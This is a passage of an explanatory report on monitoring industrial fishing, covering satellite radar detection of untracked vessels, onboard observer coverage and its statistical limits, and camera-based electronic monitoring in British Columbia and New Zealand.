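The researchers then had to choose the minimum score for a match. A threshold that is too strict counts broadcasting vessels as dark, and one that is too lenient matches dark vessels to other ships' tracks. They calculated that radar should have detected 17 million vessels with AIS over the whole period and chose the threshold that produced 17 million matches. This should make the total about right, but any single match can still be wrong. *DarkVesselNet* (2026) warns against calling an unmatched radar detection a dark vessel unless the matching rules are documented.

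In the fourth step, a second neural network classifies each vessel as a fishing vessel or another type. It uses the vessel's estimated length and 11 maps of the surrounding area, including water depth, distance from port and usual traffic. On test data it was right 90.5 percent of the time. But it was trained on vessels that broadcast AIS, and the team expects it to mislabel some fishing vessels in places such as Southeast Asia, where few do. *xView3-SAR* (2022), a public set of 991 radar images, includes vessels without AIS that human analysts labeled, to reduce a similar bias in detection software. Even a correct label means only that the object is a fishing vessel, because the network has no information on whether the vessel's gear is in the water.

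Finally, an official with access to VMS data checks whether the vessel is licensed and, if not, asks the flag state about it or sends a patrol. This has to happen quickly, since a vessel moving at ten knots can be 240 nautical miles away in a day. An archive of images taken six or twelve days apart is good for finding places that dark vessels visit regularly, but poor for catching any particular vessel.

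### How much fishing is not publicly tracked

Paolo and colleagues applied their method to Sentinel-1 images from 2017 to 2021 and detected about 63,300 vessels at any given moment, a little under half of them fishing vessels. They found that 72 to 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21 to 30 percent of other vessels. These ranges come from varying only the assumed ratio of fishing to other vessels used to calibrate the classifier, so they leave out other sources of error. The most important is that the radar misses a large share of vessels between 10 and 20 metres long. Many industrial fishing vessels are that size, so the true number of untracked vessels is probably higher.

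The images also changed the picture of where fishing takes place. AIS alone suggests that Europe and Asia have similar amounts, but 70 percent of the fishing vessels on radar were in Asia. The densest concentration from 2017 to 2019 was off the west coast of the Korean Peninsula, with about 40 vessels per 1,000 square kilometres. It peaked each May, when China closes its own waters to fishing, and fell by 85 percent when North Korea shut its borders during the pandemic. That timing suggests many of the vessels were Chinese, although radar cannot identify a flag. (Other researchers have used satellite detections off North Korea's east coast to estimate a squid catch.)

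The 75 percent figure publicized in Global Fishing Watch's *Study reveals 75 percent of the world's industrial fishing vessels are hidden* is easy to misapply because the images covered just over 15 percent of the ocean, mostly near coasts. Farther from shore, 60 to 90 percent of fishing vessels use AIS. Some of the vessels counted as untracked may also have been broadcasting where satellites receive AIS poorly.

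For tuna fishing on the high seas, the longline study by Kroodsma and colleagues is a better guide. In 24 radar images from 2019 and early 2020, they detected 493 vessels, of which 102 matched no AIS track. After allowing for small vessels the radar would have missed, they estimated that 32 to 40 percent of fishing vessels north of Madagascar were not broadcasting, compared with 10 to 12 percent near French Polynesia and Kiribati. The fleets of Taiwan and Seychelles did most of the fishing north of Madagascar, and nearly 40 percent of each fleet's vessels on the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission's register of authorized vessels were missing from AIS. All the vessels not broadcasting there could therefore plausibly have been authorized.

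### Radar in protected areas

Two papers in *Science* in July 2025 used radar to measure fishing in marine protected areas, and their results seemed to conflict. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) found industrial fishing in 47 percent of coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024. Raynor and colleagues studied only areas that ban industrial fishing and found very little. UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing* reports that they detected an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres, or five per 100,000, in the 455 areas with the most frequent images. In National Fisherman's *How satellites and AI track illegal fishing in protected oceans*, Raynor compares this with 42 per 100,000 in unprotected coastal waters.

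Most of the conflict comes from differences between the samples. Beckwith explains in *Two studies reveal global patterns of industrial fishing across marine protected areas* that Seguin's team included areas with every level of protection, many of which allow fishing. The low numbers in Raynor's sample do not prove that bans work, because governments may have put the bans where few vessels wanted to fish. Raynor says the data cannot distinguish this explanation from good enforcement. Seguin and colleagues lean towards this explanation because they found that an area's size and remoteness predicted fishing better than its official category did.

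Both teams found that AIS alone would have missed most of the vessels, with 67 percent of detections untracked in Seguin's sample and almost 90 percent in Raynor's. Untracked vessels also appeared in the protected areas of European Union countries. Seguin and Mouillot note in *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* that the EU requires AIS on vessels longer than 15 metres, so a larger vessel without it there may be breaking a rule even if it is not fishing.

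Seguin and Mouillot also asked whether the vessels on radar were fishing or just passing through. The number of radar detections in a protected area correlated strongly with the hours of fishing there in AIS data. This is good evidence that detections can measure fishing across many areas, but it would not help a prosecutor show that one vessel in one image was fishing.

### Does dark mean illegal?

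Suppose a satellite detects 100 vessels in a country's EEZ. AIS identifies 60 of them. Another 25 match confidential VMS records, of which 15 report to the coastal state under their fishing licences and 10 report only to their own flag states. How many vessels look dark depends on who is looking:

| Observer | Vessels identified | Vessels that look dark |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist with AIS data | 60 | 40 |
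| The coastal state, with AIS and its own VMS | 75 | 25 |
| An authority with AIS and all VMS data | 85 | 15 |

If the journalist reported 40 illegal vessels, the count would include 25 whose governments knew where they were. Even the remaining 15 might include a navy ship, local boats too small to need either tracking system, a false detection, or a broadcasting vessel that the software failed to match. The other 85 vessels are tracked, but any of them may be under-reporting its catch.

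*Ocean sentinel albatrosses locate illegal vessels* (Weimerskirch, Collet and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar test in the southern Indian Ocean. It puts the cost of satellite radar images for the French territories there at €1.4 million a year. The researchers fitted 169 albatrosses with loggers that detect a ship's navigation radar from up to about 5 kilometres away and send the position ashore by satellite. Albatrosses are drawn to fishing boats, so they tended to find the relevant vessels. Over six months the loggers recorded 353 encounters with vessels. In 28.2 percent of all encounters, and 36.9 percent of those in international waters, there was no AIS signal within 30 kilometres.

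French officials then compared the detections with VMS data. Around the Crozet and Kerguelen islands, most of the vessels without AIS were French Navy ships or licensed fishing boats, and none was an undeclared fishing vessel. Around Amsterdam Island, the officials found two undeclared fishing vessels. They had no VMS data for the high seas, so the evidence there cannot support the phrase "illegal vessels" in the paper's title. The loggers also missed many ships, detecting radar only 47 percent of the time when AIS placed a vessel within 5 kilometres of a bird.

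Failing to broadcast AIS is linked to breaking the law. Kroodsma and colleagues note that only a handful of the few hundred vessels on the international list of illegal fishing vessels broadcast AIS in 2020 and 2021. But the figures from Paolo and colleagues imply that roughly 20,000 industrial fishing vessels are untracked at any moment, so the listed vessels could make up only one or two percent of the untracked fleet. The list contains only vessels that somebody has caught, so the true share of offenders must be higher, but radar images cannot show how much higher.

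A gap in a vessel's AIS signal is more useful as a reason to inspect the vessel than as proof against it, especially when the same vessel goes dark repeatedly near a boundary. *Now you see them* (Adkins, 2026) describes a study of more than 3,600 apparently deliberate AIS gaps off West Africa over three years, in which 11 vessels accounted for 73 percent of the gaps. Stephen Pires, one of the criminologists who did the study, advises governments to board those vessels first and ask for their documents.

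## Recording the catch with human observers

Trackers and satellites can show where a vessel was, but the catch in its logbook is only what the crew reported. Fisheries agencies check the logbook by placing a trained observer on board who does not work for the vessel's owner and keeps a separate record of the fishing.

### From boarding to debriefing

An observer usually joins the vessel in port and lives with the crew for the whole trip. According to figures in WCPFC's *Annual Report on the Regional Observer Programme* (2026), an observed purse-seine trip between 2012 and 2025 lasted about 34 days and included about 24 sets of the net. An observed longline trip lasted about 48 days, and the observer recorded the catch from about 59,000 hooks.

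For each set, the observer notes the time, position, gear and catch, including which fish the crew kept and which it threw back. Longliners bring fish aboard one at a time, so an observer can count them. Purse seiners load tuna by the tonne, so the observer has to estimate the weight and the mix of species.

Observers can't watch the whole haul, because hauling a longline takes hours and they also have to eat, sleep and fill in forms. Griffiths, Lennert-Cody and colleagues (2021) report in *Update on Operational Longline Observer Data Required Under Resolution C-19-08* that one eastern Pacific fleet's observed sets held 18 percent of its hooks in 2017, but observers watched only 10 percent. Some of the catch also never reaches the deck. Debski, Pierre and Knowles (2016), in *Observer coverage to monitor seabird captures in pelagic longline fisheries*, cite a project on 11 longliners in which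 observers saw 176 seabirds caught as the line went out, but only 85 carcasses came back up.

After the trip, a debriefer goes through the forms with the observer, corrects any errors they can still fix, and grades the observer's work. *Status of Observer Data Management* (Panizza, Vidal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pacific island programs debriefed about 99 percent of purse-seine trips in 2024 and 2025, but only about 55 percent of longline trips. Staff then enter the records in a regional database run by the Pacific Community, the WCPFC's scientific provider. By July 2026 they had entered only about half of the purse-seine records received for 2025. At that pace, observer data can help to audit last year's catch but come too late to show a government that its fleet is about to exceed this year's quota.

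### Science and enforcement

The treaty behind the WCPFC gives observers a scientific job and an enforcement job. For the scientific job, they collect data for estimating the catch and the bycatch (animals caught unintentionally). For enforcement, they fill in a summary form with yes-or-no questions about the crew's conduct. An observer cannot fine a captain or order a vessel to port, but a "yes" on the form can become an alleged infringement, which the flag state then investigates.

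Many of these answers concern misreporting. A tally published by WCPFC in 2026 includes 150 observer reports of purse seiners misrecording discards of target species and 139 reports of them recording species inaccurately. Not all of this is cheating, and the commission's secretariat took the figures as a sign that crews need more training.

Scientists and compliance officers need different evidence from observers. Scientists want a record of every encounter with a protected species, so the forms count a dolphin riding the bow wave as an "interaction". A compliance officer cannot easily tell that record from a violation. In 2025 the Pacific Community stopped sending observers' allegations to the commission's case system until members could agree on a better process. As a result, as of July 2026 the system was missing cases from part of 2024 and all later cases. PINA's *WCPFC seeks stronger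 action on fishing violations reported by observers* (2026) reported in December that members still disagreed about how much of an observer's record to send with an allegation. Most wanted to send only the relevant parts and let investigators ask for more.

### Why longliners carry fewer observers

Observer coverage is the share of fishing that observers watch, counted in trips, days, sets or hooks. The WCPFC requires an observer on every tropical purse-seine trip, except in some domestic fleets. It requires only 5 percent coverage on longliners that fish on the high seas or in more than one country's waters. The other main Pacific tuna RFMO also has a 5 percent rule for longliners, and the rule is common elsewhere.

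Purse seiners carry observers partly because some of the rules they fish under are almost impossible to check from shore, such as the ban on fishing near a fish aggregating device (FAD) during a closure. Coastal states also have more control over purse seiners. Most Pacific island countries require an observer on each one, according to *Tuna Wars* (2026), a podcast from the Australian broadcaster SBS, and owners must accept this to get access to their waters. In the eastern Pacific, full observer coverage of large purse seiners is tied to an international agreement to protect dolphins.

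Longliners are harder to staff with observers. Those from distant countries may stay at sea for many months, and Pacific observers were at first reluctant to work on the large freezer vessels. Griffiths and colleagues add that in the eastern Pacific each country must pay for its own longline observers, which makes cost a major obstacle.

Longline catches need no less checking, since longliners have national quotas for bigeye. The WCPFC conceded in its annual report, which Ligaiula reported on, that the gap in coverage between the two gears had sometimes made violations harder to detect.

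INFOFISH's *Nations agree on revised tuna strategy but concerns over vessel monitoring remains* describes a commission deal that lets members catch 10 percent more bigeye if they raise observer coverage of their longline fleets to 10 percent. Bubba Cook of the World Wildlife Fund objected that coverage should rise for the sake of science and compliance, not in exchange for more fishing. The deal gives fleets a reason to accept observers, but it also increases the catch that needs checking.

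### Coverage during and after the pandemic

The WCPFC suspended its observer requirement for purse-seine vessels in 2020 because of COVID-19 and restored it from January 2023. RNZ (2022) reported that coverage had dropped to zero, but the table from Panizza and colleagues shows that some observers kept working. In 2021, nearly all of them were on vessels from Papua New Guinea, the Solomon Islands and the Philippines.

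| Year | Purse-seine trips, estimated from VMS | Trips with a confirmed observer | Trips with records received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,085 | 310 (15%) | 310 (15%) |
| 2022 | 2,173 | 377 (17%) | 358 (16%) |
| 2023 | 2,119 | 1,585 (75%) | 1,457 (69%) |
| 2024 | 2,461 | 2,189 (89%) | 2,102 (85%) |
| 2025, so far | 2,217 | 1,880 (85%) | 1,809 (82%) |

The paper's text lists 85 percent as the share of 2025 trips with records received, but 85 percent is the share with a confirmed observer. Based on the counts, records were received for 82 percent of trips.

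Closed borders stranded some observers on their vessels. Others lost steady work and left for different jobs, so the programs had to train replacements. VMS continued to track the purse seiners during the suspension, but most had no independent observer aboard to see whether the crew was fishing at a FAD.

Even after the recovery, the records fall short of the 100 percent rule. Not all of the 337 trips in 2025 without a confirmed observer broke the rule, because some vessels may not have fished and some programs had not yet sent lists of their placements. The shortfall varies by fleet. Papua New Guinea's fleet had a confirmed observer on every trip, compared with 65 percent of trips for Japan, 63 percent for South Korea and 22 percent for the European Union.

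Observer records covered 6.7 percent of the hooks set by longliners in 2024 and 4.1 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure will probably rise as late records arrive. Both figures include domestic fleets that are not subject to the 5 percent rule, so they do not directly measure compliance.

For that test, the scientists compare the coverage each flag state reports with the data it has submitted. China reported 10.3 percent coverage for 2025, but its records covered only 3.1 percent of the days its vessels fished. For 2024, Vanuatu reported observers on 6 of 48 trips, or 12.5 percent, but the data showed 5 of 118 trips, or 4.2 percent. Vanuatu's gap came mainly from different estimates of how many trips its fleet had made. An auditor therefore needs an independent count of all the fishing, such as one from VMS, as well as the observers' records.

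### What a 5 percent sample can detect

Suppose an agency places observers at random on 5 percent of a fleet's trips. Each trip then has a 95 percent chance of sailing without one. If a forbidden practice occurs on k trips, the chance that observers miss all of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, so:

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − 0.95^k

For 20 percent coverage, 0.80 replaces 0.95.

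| Trips on which the practice occurs (k) | Chance of seeing it with 5% coverage | Chance with 20% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 4 | 19% | 59% |
| 14 | 51% | 96% |
| 45 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

A 5 percent sample is therefore fairly good at showing that a practice is widespread but poor at catching any one offender. A longliner that makes four trips a year and cheats on all of them has about a four-in-five chance of going the whole year without an observer aboard.

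Estimating how often a practice occurs is harder than detecting it. If a fleet makes 1,000 trips and illegally discards part of its catch on 45 of them, observers on 50 trips would expect to see this about twice. But by chance, they could easily see it anywhere from zero to five times. Since each observed trip represents 20 trips by the fleet, their estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 trips.

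These calculations assume that the observer notices the practice and that the crew behaves as it would with no observer aboard. The second assumption is more doubtful because the crew knows the observer is there. A change in fishing or reporting caused by an observer's presence is called the observer effect.

More coverage does little to correct it. Suppose crews illegally discard 2 percent of their fish when watched and 10 percent when alone. With 5 percent coverage, the true rate for the fleet is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.6 percent, but the observers' records point to 2 percent. With 20 percent coverage, the true rate falls to 8.4 percent because observers deter more of the discarding, yet the records still point to 2 percent. The larger sample only makes managers more confident in the wrong number. If p is the coverage, w the rate when watched and u the rate when unwatched, the error is:

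(1 − p) × (u − w)

It disappears when every trip carries an observer, or when crews behave the same way with and without one.

### The observer effect in the US Atlantic fleet

*Quantification of "observer effect" in the United States Atlantic pelagic longline fishery* (Morrell, Dettloff and colleagues, 2024) measured how reported catches differ when an observer is on board. US captains must record every set's catch in a logbook, and observers cover at least 8 percent of sets in each area and season. The study compared 20,704 sets that observers recorded between 1992 and 2016 with 25,739 logbook sets made without an observer.

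Since these were different sets, a gap in the catch could reflect differences in the fishing. The team's statistical model therefore adjusted for the area, season, year, water temperature, vessel, number of hooks and how long they were in the water. It also used the number of light sticks, which attract swordfish, as a sign of what the crew was trying to catch. The table shows the number of fish observers reported per set divided by the number captains reported per set.

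| Species | Observer reports relative to logbooks |
|---|---|
| Skipjack tuna | 5.37 |
| Sailfish | 3.96 |
| Blue marlin | 3.15 |
| Coastal sharks | 2.02 |
| Bluefin tuna | 1.37 |
| Yellowfin tuna | 1.04 |
| Swordfish | 0.99 |
| Bigeye tuna | 0.95 |

The captains' figures were close for yellowfin, swordfish and bigeye, the fish they were trying to sell. Fish dealers report these landings separately, so a false logbook entry is easier to detect. The largest gaps were for fish that crews usually throw back, either because they are worth little, like skipjack, or because US longliners may not keep them, like marlin and sailfish. The gap for bluefin matters most for a catch limit, because ICCAT counts dead discards against the western bluefin quota.

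The gap was similar for protected animals. Observers reported 5,324 leatherback turtles per 100,000 sets, and captains reported 1,380. Observers also recorded 397 encounters with pilot whales and Risso's dolphins, while captains recorded none in about 270,000 sets. Part of that difference may come from the logbook form, which did not list the two animals until 2007.

The study can't separate captains who left fish out of the logbook when alone from crews who fished differently when watched. The pattern across species suggests that omissions explain most of the difference, since a change in fishing would have to raise the catch of marlin without much affecting swordfish on the same lines. If crews also avoided turtles when an observer was watching, the true gap for turtles would be larger. The team dropped about 80 percent of the logbook sets, mostly because a captain had left a field blank,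 and observers had sailed on fewer than half of the vessels in the fleet. Captains who skip fields may also record catches carelessly, so the real discrepancies could be greater.

### The case for 20 percent

Griffiths and colleagues tested whether observer data could reproduce a catch that scientists already thought they knew. They took four longline fleets in the eastern Pacific from 2016 to 2018, without naming them, and estimated each fleet's catch of bigeye and yellowfin:

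estimated catch = (fish kept ÷ hooks observed) × all hooks the fleet set

They then compared the estimate with the catch the fleet's government had reported. In 19 of the 24 comparisons, the reported catch fell outside the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval. The match was closest for the fleet with 20 percent coverage. Its bigeye estimates were 91 to 101 percent of the reported catch, although its yellowfin estimates were 15 to 20 percent too high.

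The percentage of coverage explains only part of this, and where and when the observers sailed evidently mattered too. One fleet had observers on sets with 14 to 19 percent of its hooks, but the estimates for bigeye were only 31 to 46 percent of the reported catch. Its vessels were spread over 80 degrees of latitude, and the observers had not sampled them evenly. Another fleet had only 4 to 6 percent coverage and no observers for six months of 2018, yet its bigeye estimates were 84 to 95 percent of the reported catch.

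The test also treats the governments' own figures as correct. That is reasonable for judging a sampling method, but not for catching a government that under-reports. If estimates from observer data can miss a fleet's reported bigeye catch by more than half, a mismatch of that size is weak evidence of cheating.

Pew's *Tuna Fisheries Would Benefit From More Onboard Observers, New Research Shows* describes a second study, in which scientists at Shanghai Ocean University and the University of Maine used observer data from 103 Pacific longliners to simulate higher coverage. They also recommended at least 20 percent coverage. The estimates became about 50 percent more accurate on average across all species.

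Estimating the catch of rare species takes far more observer coverage. Debski and colleagues cite a calculation that 20 percent coverage is enough to estimate the catch of a species that makes up 35 percent of the total to within 10 percent, nine times out of ten. For a species that makes up less than 0.1 percent, the same precision takes more than 50 percent coverage. They concluded that 5 percent coverage could show that a fleet was catching seabirds but not how many. In August 2026, the WCPFC's scientific committee advised that 10 percent coverage would give reasonably good bycatch estimates for common species. So 20 percent is a sensible target for common fish, but reaching it does not make the data reliable for rare species.

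Governments have been slow to act on this advice. IATTC staff recommended 20 percent observer coverage every year from 2017, but as of 2021 the members had not agreed. The WCPFC put off a decision at its 2025 meeting, according to the International Seafood Sustainability Foundation (ISSF). In December 2026 the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, again urged the commission to require 20 percent (PINA, *Earth Island Institute urges WCPFC to require 20 percent observer coverage*, 2026). The scientific committee recommended considering cameras as well as human observers to expand coverage.

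### Employment, intimidation and safety

Observers are more independent on purse seiners than on longliners. Pacific island programs, including one that the Parties to the Nauru Agreement run jointly, covered more than 80 percent of the tropical purse-seine catch in 2025 but only about 2 percent of the longline catch. Their observers work for coastal states, which want foreign fleets to follow the rules. Much of the other longline data comes from flag states, so governments with little incentive to find violations often choose the observers.

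Observers depend on the crew for food, a bed and medical help, often weeks from port, no matter who employs them. An honest report can lead to the owner being fined or losing a licence, which gives the crew a reason to bribe or threaten the observer. The table shows the outcomes of the complaints that WCPFC logged from 2015 to 2025.

| Complaint | Cases | Still open | No infraction found | Warning | Sanction |
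|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault, obstruction or intimidation | 173 | 86 | 76 | 9 | 2 |
| Request not to report an event | 127 | 72 | 45 | 7 | 3 |
| Poor food, accommodation or medical care | 102 | 42 | 43 | 7 | 10 |

Flag states have closed 87 of the cases of assault, obstruction or intimidation and imposed a sanction in two. Eleven cases from 2015 are still open. Investigators may often have had only conflicting accounts from the observer and the crew, so a finding of no infraction does not show that the complaint was false. The table has no cases from 2024 or 2025, but the halt in data transfers could explain that.

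Bribery is even harder to count. An attempted bribe would fall under requests not to report, but an observer who takes the money has no reason to mention it, so the 127 cases come from observers who refused or at least reported the request afterwards.

Some observers have died or disappeared at sea. Eritara Aati Kaierua, an observer from Kiribati, died aboard the Taiwanese purse seiner *Win Far 636* in March 2020. The WCPFC's secretariat has received reports of seven safety incidents since 2017, a category that includes deaths, disappearances, injuries and threats. Flag states closed six without finding an infraction, and one remains open.

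The main safeguard is a two-way satellite communicator that lets observers call for help without using the ship's radio. WCPFC audits have confirmed that the national programs now issue these devices, although the secretariat still has to remind members to keep them activated and maintained. A separate rule sets out what captains, flag states and observer programs must do if an observer dies, goes missing or faces threats. That rule was due for review by 2019, but by July 2026 no member had proposed changing it.

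## Recording the catch with cameras

Most longline trips have no observer, and crews on the rest know they are being watched. Electronic monitoring instead records every trip with cameras and sensors on the vessel, and a reviewer ashore later watches some or all of the footage. If the reviewer picks hauls at random after the vessel returns, the crew can't know in advance which of its reports will be checked.

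### From the deck to the reviewer

*Overview of the rollout of on-board cameras on commercial fishing vessels* (Bolger, 2024), a briefing for New Zealand's fisheries minister, describes how the country's camera system works. Each vessel carries two to four cameras, a small server and a screen that shows the skipper what the cameras are recording. The server sends the footage ashore over the mobile network, and software matches it to the vessel's electronic logbook. Reviewers watch a random selection of hauls, and they watch a larger share in fisheries that are more likely to catch threatened animals. They record the catch, compare it with the crew's report and pass serious discrepancies to compliance officers. In the first six months they reviewed about 2,100 fishing events and referred 41.

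Reviewers can play footage faster than real time, according to *Designing EM reviewing rates for WCPFC fisheries*, but a fleet still records more than a government can cheaply watch. Software can reduce the amount of footage to review. Inside Government's *Govt zooms in on commercial fishing vessel camera rollout* describes New Zealand's plan to use machine learning to recognise activities worth recording, such as setting or hauling a net. People still did the counting, but Bolger hoped that more AI would cut the cost of sending, processing and storing footage.

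### The British Columbia audit

In British Columbia, more than 200 small boats catch halibut, sablefish and rockfish with hooks and traps. Before 2006, a boat licensed for one species threw back the others, often dead, and nobody had a reliable count of them. Many boats had a crew of one or two, so an observer on every trip would have cost too much. The government told the industry it would get tradeable quotas if it solved the problem and lose the fishery if it did not. *Monitoring bycatch* (Stanley, McElderry and colleagues, 2009) describes the result.

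Cameras record every haul, and a winch sensor linked to GPS shows where and when it took place. The captain writes in a logbook how many fish of each species came up, including those thrown back. Within two weeks of landing, a reviewer picks about a tenth of the trip's hauls at random, counts the fish on the video and compares the counts with the captain's. If the two counts agree within set tolerances, the logbook becomes the official record for the whole trip. If they don't, the owner may have to pay for a review of all the footage and for an observer on the next trip.

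As a second check, independent staff count and weigh the fish during unloading at the dock, because a crew could record fish honestly and then use them as bait, land them illegally or dump them before reaching port. They count the fish as well as weigh them because the average weight of yelloweye rockfish varies too much between trips for the total weight to reveal missing fish.

Suppose a trip has 20 hauls and the captain misreports five of them. Under the British Columbia rule, the reviewer watches two. The chance that both are honest is 15/20 × 14/19, or about 55 percent, so the chance of catching at least one false entry is 45 percent. If the captain does this on five trips, the chance rises to:

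1 − 0.55⁵ ≈ 95%

A captain who fails the check may then have to pay for a review of all 20 hauls instead of the usual two. To save money, the industry and government considered halving the review rate to one haul per trip. This would lower the chance of catching the captain to 25 percent over one trip and 76 percent over five.

These figures hold only if each false entry is large enough to exceed the tolerances. Managers worried that captains would stay just inside them by leaving 5 percent of a species out of the logbook and dumping another 5 percent before port. Stanley and colleagues looked for this in the yelloweye catch for the year to March 2009. In the 2,968 hauls that reviewers watched, captains had recorded 8,099 yelloweye and the video showed 8,101, which leaves little room for false logbooks. Across the whole fishery, captains recorded 72,384 and dock staff counted 72,152, so there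 was little dumping if the logbooks were accurate. Scaling up the video counts to the whole fishery gave 71,666 fish, but with a margin of error of roughly 30 percent, that estimate alone could not have ruled out a 10 percent deception.

Fishers who helped design the audit had predicted this. They said that counting fish accurately enough to pass was already hard, so few captains would risk deliberately underreporting by even a few fish.

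The audit is weaker when usable footage is missing. Reviewers missed the 10 percent target on 9 percent of trips, down from 15 percent in the first year, and reviewed no footage from 6 percent. Sometimes the equipment had broken down or the crew had not switched it on, and sometimes the lighting was poor or water and slime covered the lens. But a crew that can make its camera fail can choose which hauls escape the random selection, so Stanley and colleagues advised managers to look for repeat offenders. A later thesis, *Validation of Hook-and-Line Catch Estimates*, examined this weakness using species such as lingcod and dogfish, and found that the reviewed hauls were representative and the catch data mostly good.

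Stebbins (2011), in *Catch Accounting using Integrated Monitoring and an Audit Approach*, puts the cost at about C$200 per day at sea, or 3 percent of the value of the landed fish. Reviewing all the footage would have raised this to about C$500, and using observers to about C$800. Stebbins worked for the company that did the monitoring, but took the figures from a 2011 paper by Stanley and colleagues.

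### What crews reported once cameras arrived

New Zealand began requiring cameras on inshore vessels in August 2023 and completed the rollout in 2025. The plan covered about 255 of the country's roughly 800 commercial vessels, and those 255 take about 85 percent of the inshore finfish catch. Officials compared what crews reported after the cameras were installed to what the same vessels had reported from 2018 until then. The table combines Bolger's figures with later ones from RNZ's *Fishers more 'vigilant' with reporting after on-boat cameras introduced* (2024) and the Otago Daily Times' *Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase*.

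| Crews' reports, compared with before | February 2024 | April 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 2.5 times | About 7 times | 6.1 times |
| Albatrosses | 3.7 times | More than 3 times | Not given |
| Volume of fish discarded | Up 30% | Up 46% | Not given |

By February 2024, trawler crews were also reporting 12.8 times as many discards of undersized snapper.

The reported numbers most likely rose because crews had been leaving animals and discards out of their reports. If cameras change how crews fish, they should make them more careful, which wouldn't increase the catch of dolphins. If the true numbers stayed the same, a 6.1-fold rise means that crews had previously reported at most 16 percent of the dolphins, and a 46 percent rise means that they had reported at most 68 percent of the discards. These are upper limits because crews may still leave some out. Jeremy Helson,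 head of the industry body Seafood New Zealand, told RNZ that the rise was probably mostly due to people being "much more vigilant", although the season also played a part.

The direction of the ratios is more reliable than their exact values. Dolphin captures are rare, and 1News' *Fears for NZ dolphins as commercial fishing vessels going unmonitored* (2024) counted only 10 deaths in the first months of the rollout. A few more could change the ratio a lot, which may be why it jumped from 2.5 to 7 in two months. The comparison would also overstate the effect of cameras if reporting was already improving, as it seems to have been on surface longliners, where most of the rise in reported seabird captures came before the cameras. Crews reported 0.053 seabirds per thousand hooks in 2020, 0.175 in 2023 and 0.201 in 2024, the first year with cameras on the whole fleet, according to the Ministry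 for Primary Industries' *Annual Report to the Commission Part 1* (2026).

An earlier trial on New Zealand snapper vessels isolates the effect better. ACAP's *Onboard cameras double the rate of seabird bycatch* describes how researchers used a statistical model to test whether cameras affected crews' reports. Crews on participating vessels reported catching 0.0044 seabirds per thousand hooks before the trial and 0.0089 during it. Fisheries New Zealand's *Protected species capture interactions* (2023) compared crews' reports with estimates of the true number of captures. The two roughly agreed when a vessel carried cameras, even if nobody had watched the footage. Crews with neither cameras nor an observer reported fewer captures than estimated, although the estimates were probably too high.

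A similar change occurred in one Australian longline fishery, where logbook reports of turtles rose about tenfold after cameras were introduced, according to a 2019 study by Emery and colleagues that Brown, Saccomanno and Gilmer cite in *Accurately estimating catch*. EM4Fish's *Australia's Perspectives on the Benefits of Electronic Monitoring* says that Australia also uses an audit, in which reviewers must watch at least 10 percent of each boat's hauls and at least one a month.

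By 2025, crews on New Zealand's surface longliners had reported 97 percent of the captures of protected species that reviewers found on video. This is strong evidence that crews report honestly when a camera is running. The figure excludes any animals that the reviewers missed and any caught on the 8 percent of hooks that the cameras did not record.

### When only some vessels carry cameras

A rule that requires 20 percent monitoring doesn't specify which 20 percent to monitor. Brown, of the University of Tasmania, and Saccomanno and Gilmer, of the conservation group The Nature Conservancy, simulated different ways of choosing in 2025. They ran a fictional fleet of 50 tuna longliners through 1,000 versions of a fishing year. For each version, they compared the true catch rate with the rate a manager would estimate under each of three monitoring designs.

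| Design | Error in a single year if the choice is random | Underestimate if the choice favours low catches |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras on all vessels, review of 20% of sets | Within about 19% | Not tested |
| Cameras on 20% of vessels, review of 20% of their sets | From 50% too low to 70% too high | Up to 60% |
| Observers on 20% of trips, recording 75% of their sets | From 40% too low to 50% too high | Up to 80% |

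The single-year errors are for a common market species. For a rare animal such as a turtle, the error under the first design was about 34 percent.

The second design does worse partly because it covers only 4 percent of all sets (20 percent of 20 percent). But the first design still gave the steadiest estimates when the researchers equalized the number of reviewed sets. Sets by the same vessel or on the same trip tend to be similar, so watching many of them reveals less about the rest of the fleet. Putting cameras on every vessel also prevents owners with something to hide from opting out.

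The last column needs more caution, because the researchers chose how strongly to favour low catches. This bias represents owners with cleaner vessels volunteering for cameras in the camera design, and the observer effect in the observer design. The simulation therefore shows how misleading a partial sample can be, but not how often real fleets manipulate one. The researchers recommend cameras on every vessel and random review of at least 20 percent of fishing.

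### How cameras compare with observers

Cameras are much cheaper than putting an observer on every trip, but they can cost more than the limited observer coverage they replace. Bolger expected New Zealand's program to cost NZ$15.3 million a year to run, or about NZ$60,000 per vessel, and to save at most NZ$5 million on observers. In 2025 the government proposed charging quota owners for part of the cost from October 2026.

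Reviewers can identify many species on video, but not all. Seabird experts who examined New Zealand footage could name the species in 97 percent of cases. Crews had named the species of only about one in eight of the seabirds they reported in 2025. In British Columbia, reviewers could not tell some rockfish apart on video, so crews must keep every rockfish for dock staff to identify. Reviewers can also count fish on video, but managers need an average weight from fish weighed at the dock to convert that count into tonnes.

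Cameras can't replace an observer's scientific work. On New Zealand longliners, observers recorded the sex and maturity of fish, examined their stomach contents and collected the hard parts used to work out their age. Fisheries New Zealand's *Observer Coverage Summary* reports that observer coverage fell substantially in the fleets that received cameras, so New Zealand may count its catch better but lose some of the data it needs to set the limit.

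Reviewers also miss some of the catch in the footage. For *Detecting seabird captures via video observation*, researchers attached a known number of dummy seabirds to longlines and had reviewers look for them in footage of the haul. The main reviewer found 88.7 percent of them, and combining several reviewers' results raised this to 94.3 percent. Spray on the lens hid some of the dummies they missed.

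Crews can't bribe or threaten a camera, but they can leave its lens dirty or its power off, so gaps in the footage need the same follow-up as missing VMS reports. Some gaps are legal. New Zealand has allowed crews to turn cameras off while at anchor or drifting since December 2025, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries (2025). An earlier proposal would also have allowed this on trips to and from port, and Chelsea McGaw of the conservation group Forest & Bird warned that the proposal would create "black spots". The final rule keeps cameras on during trips to and from fishing grounds.

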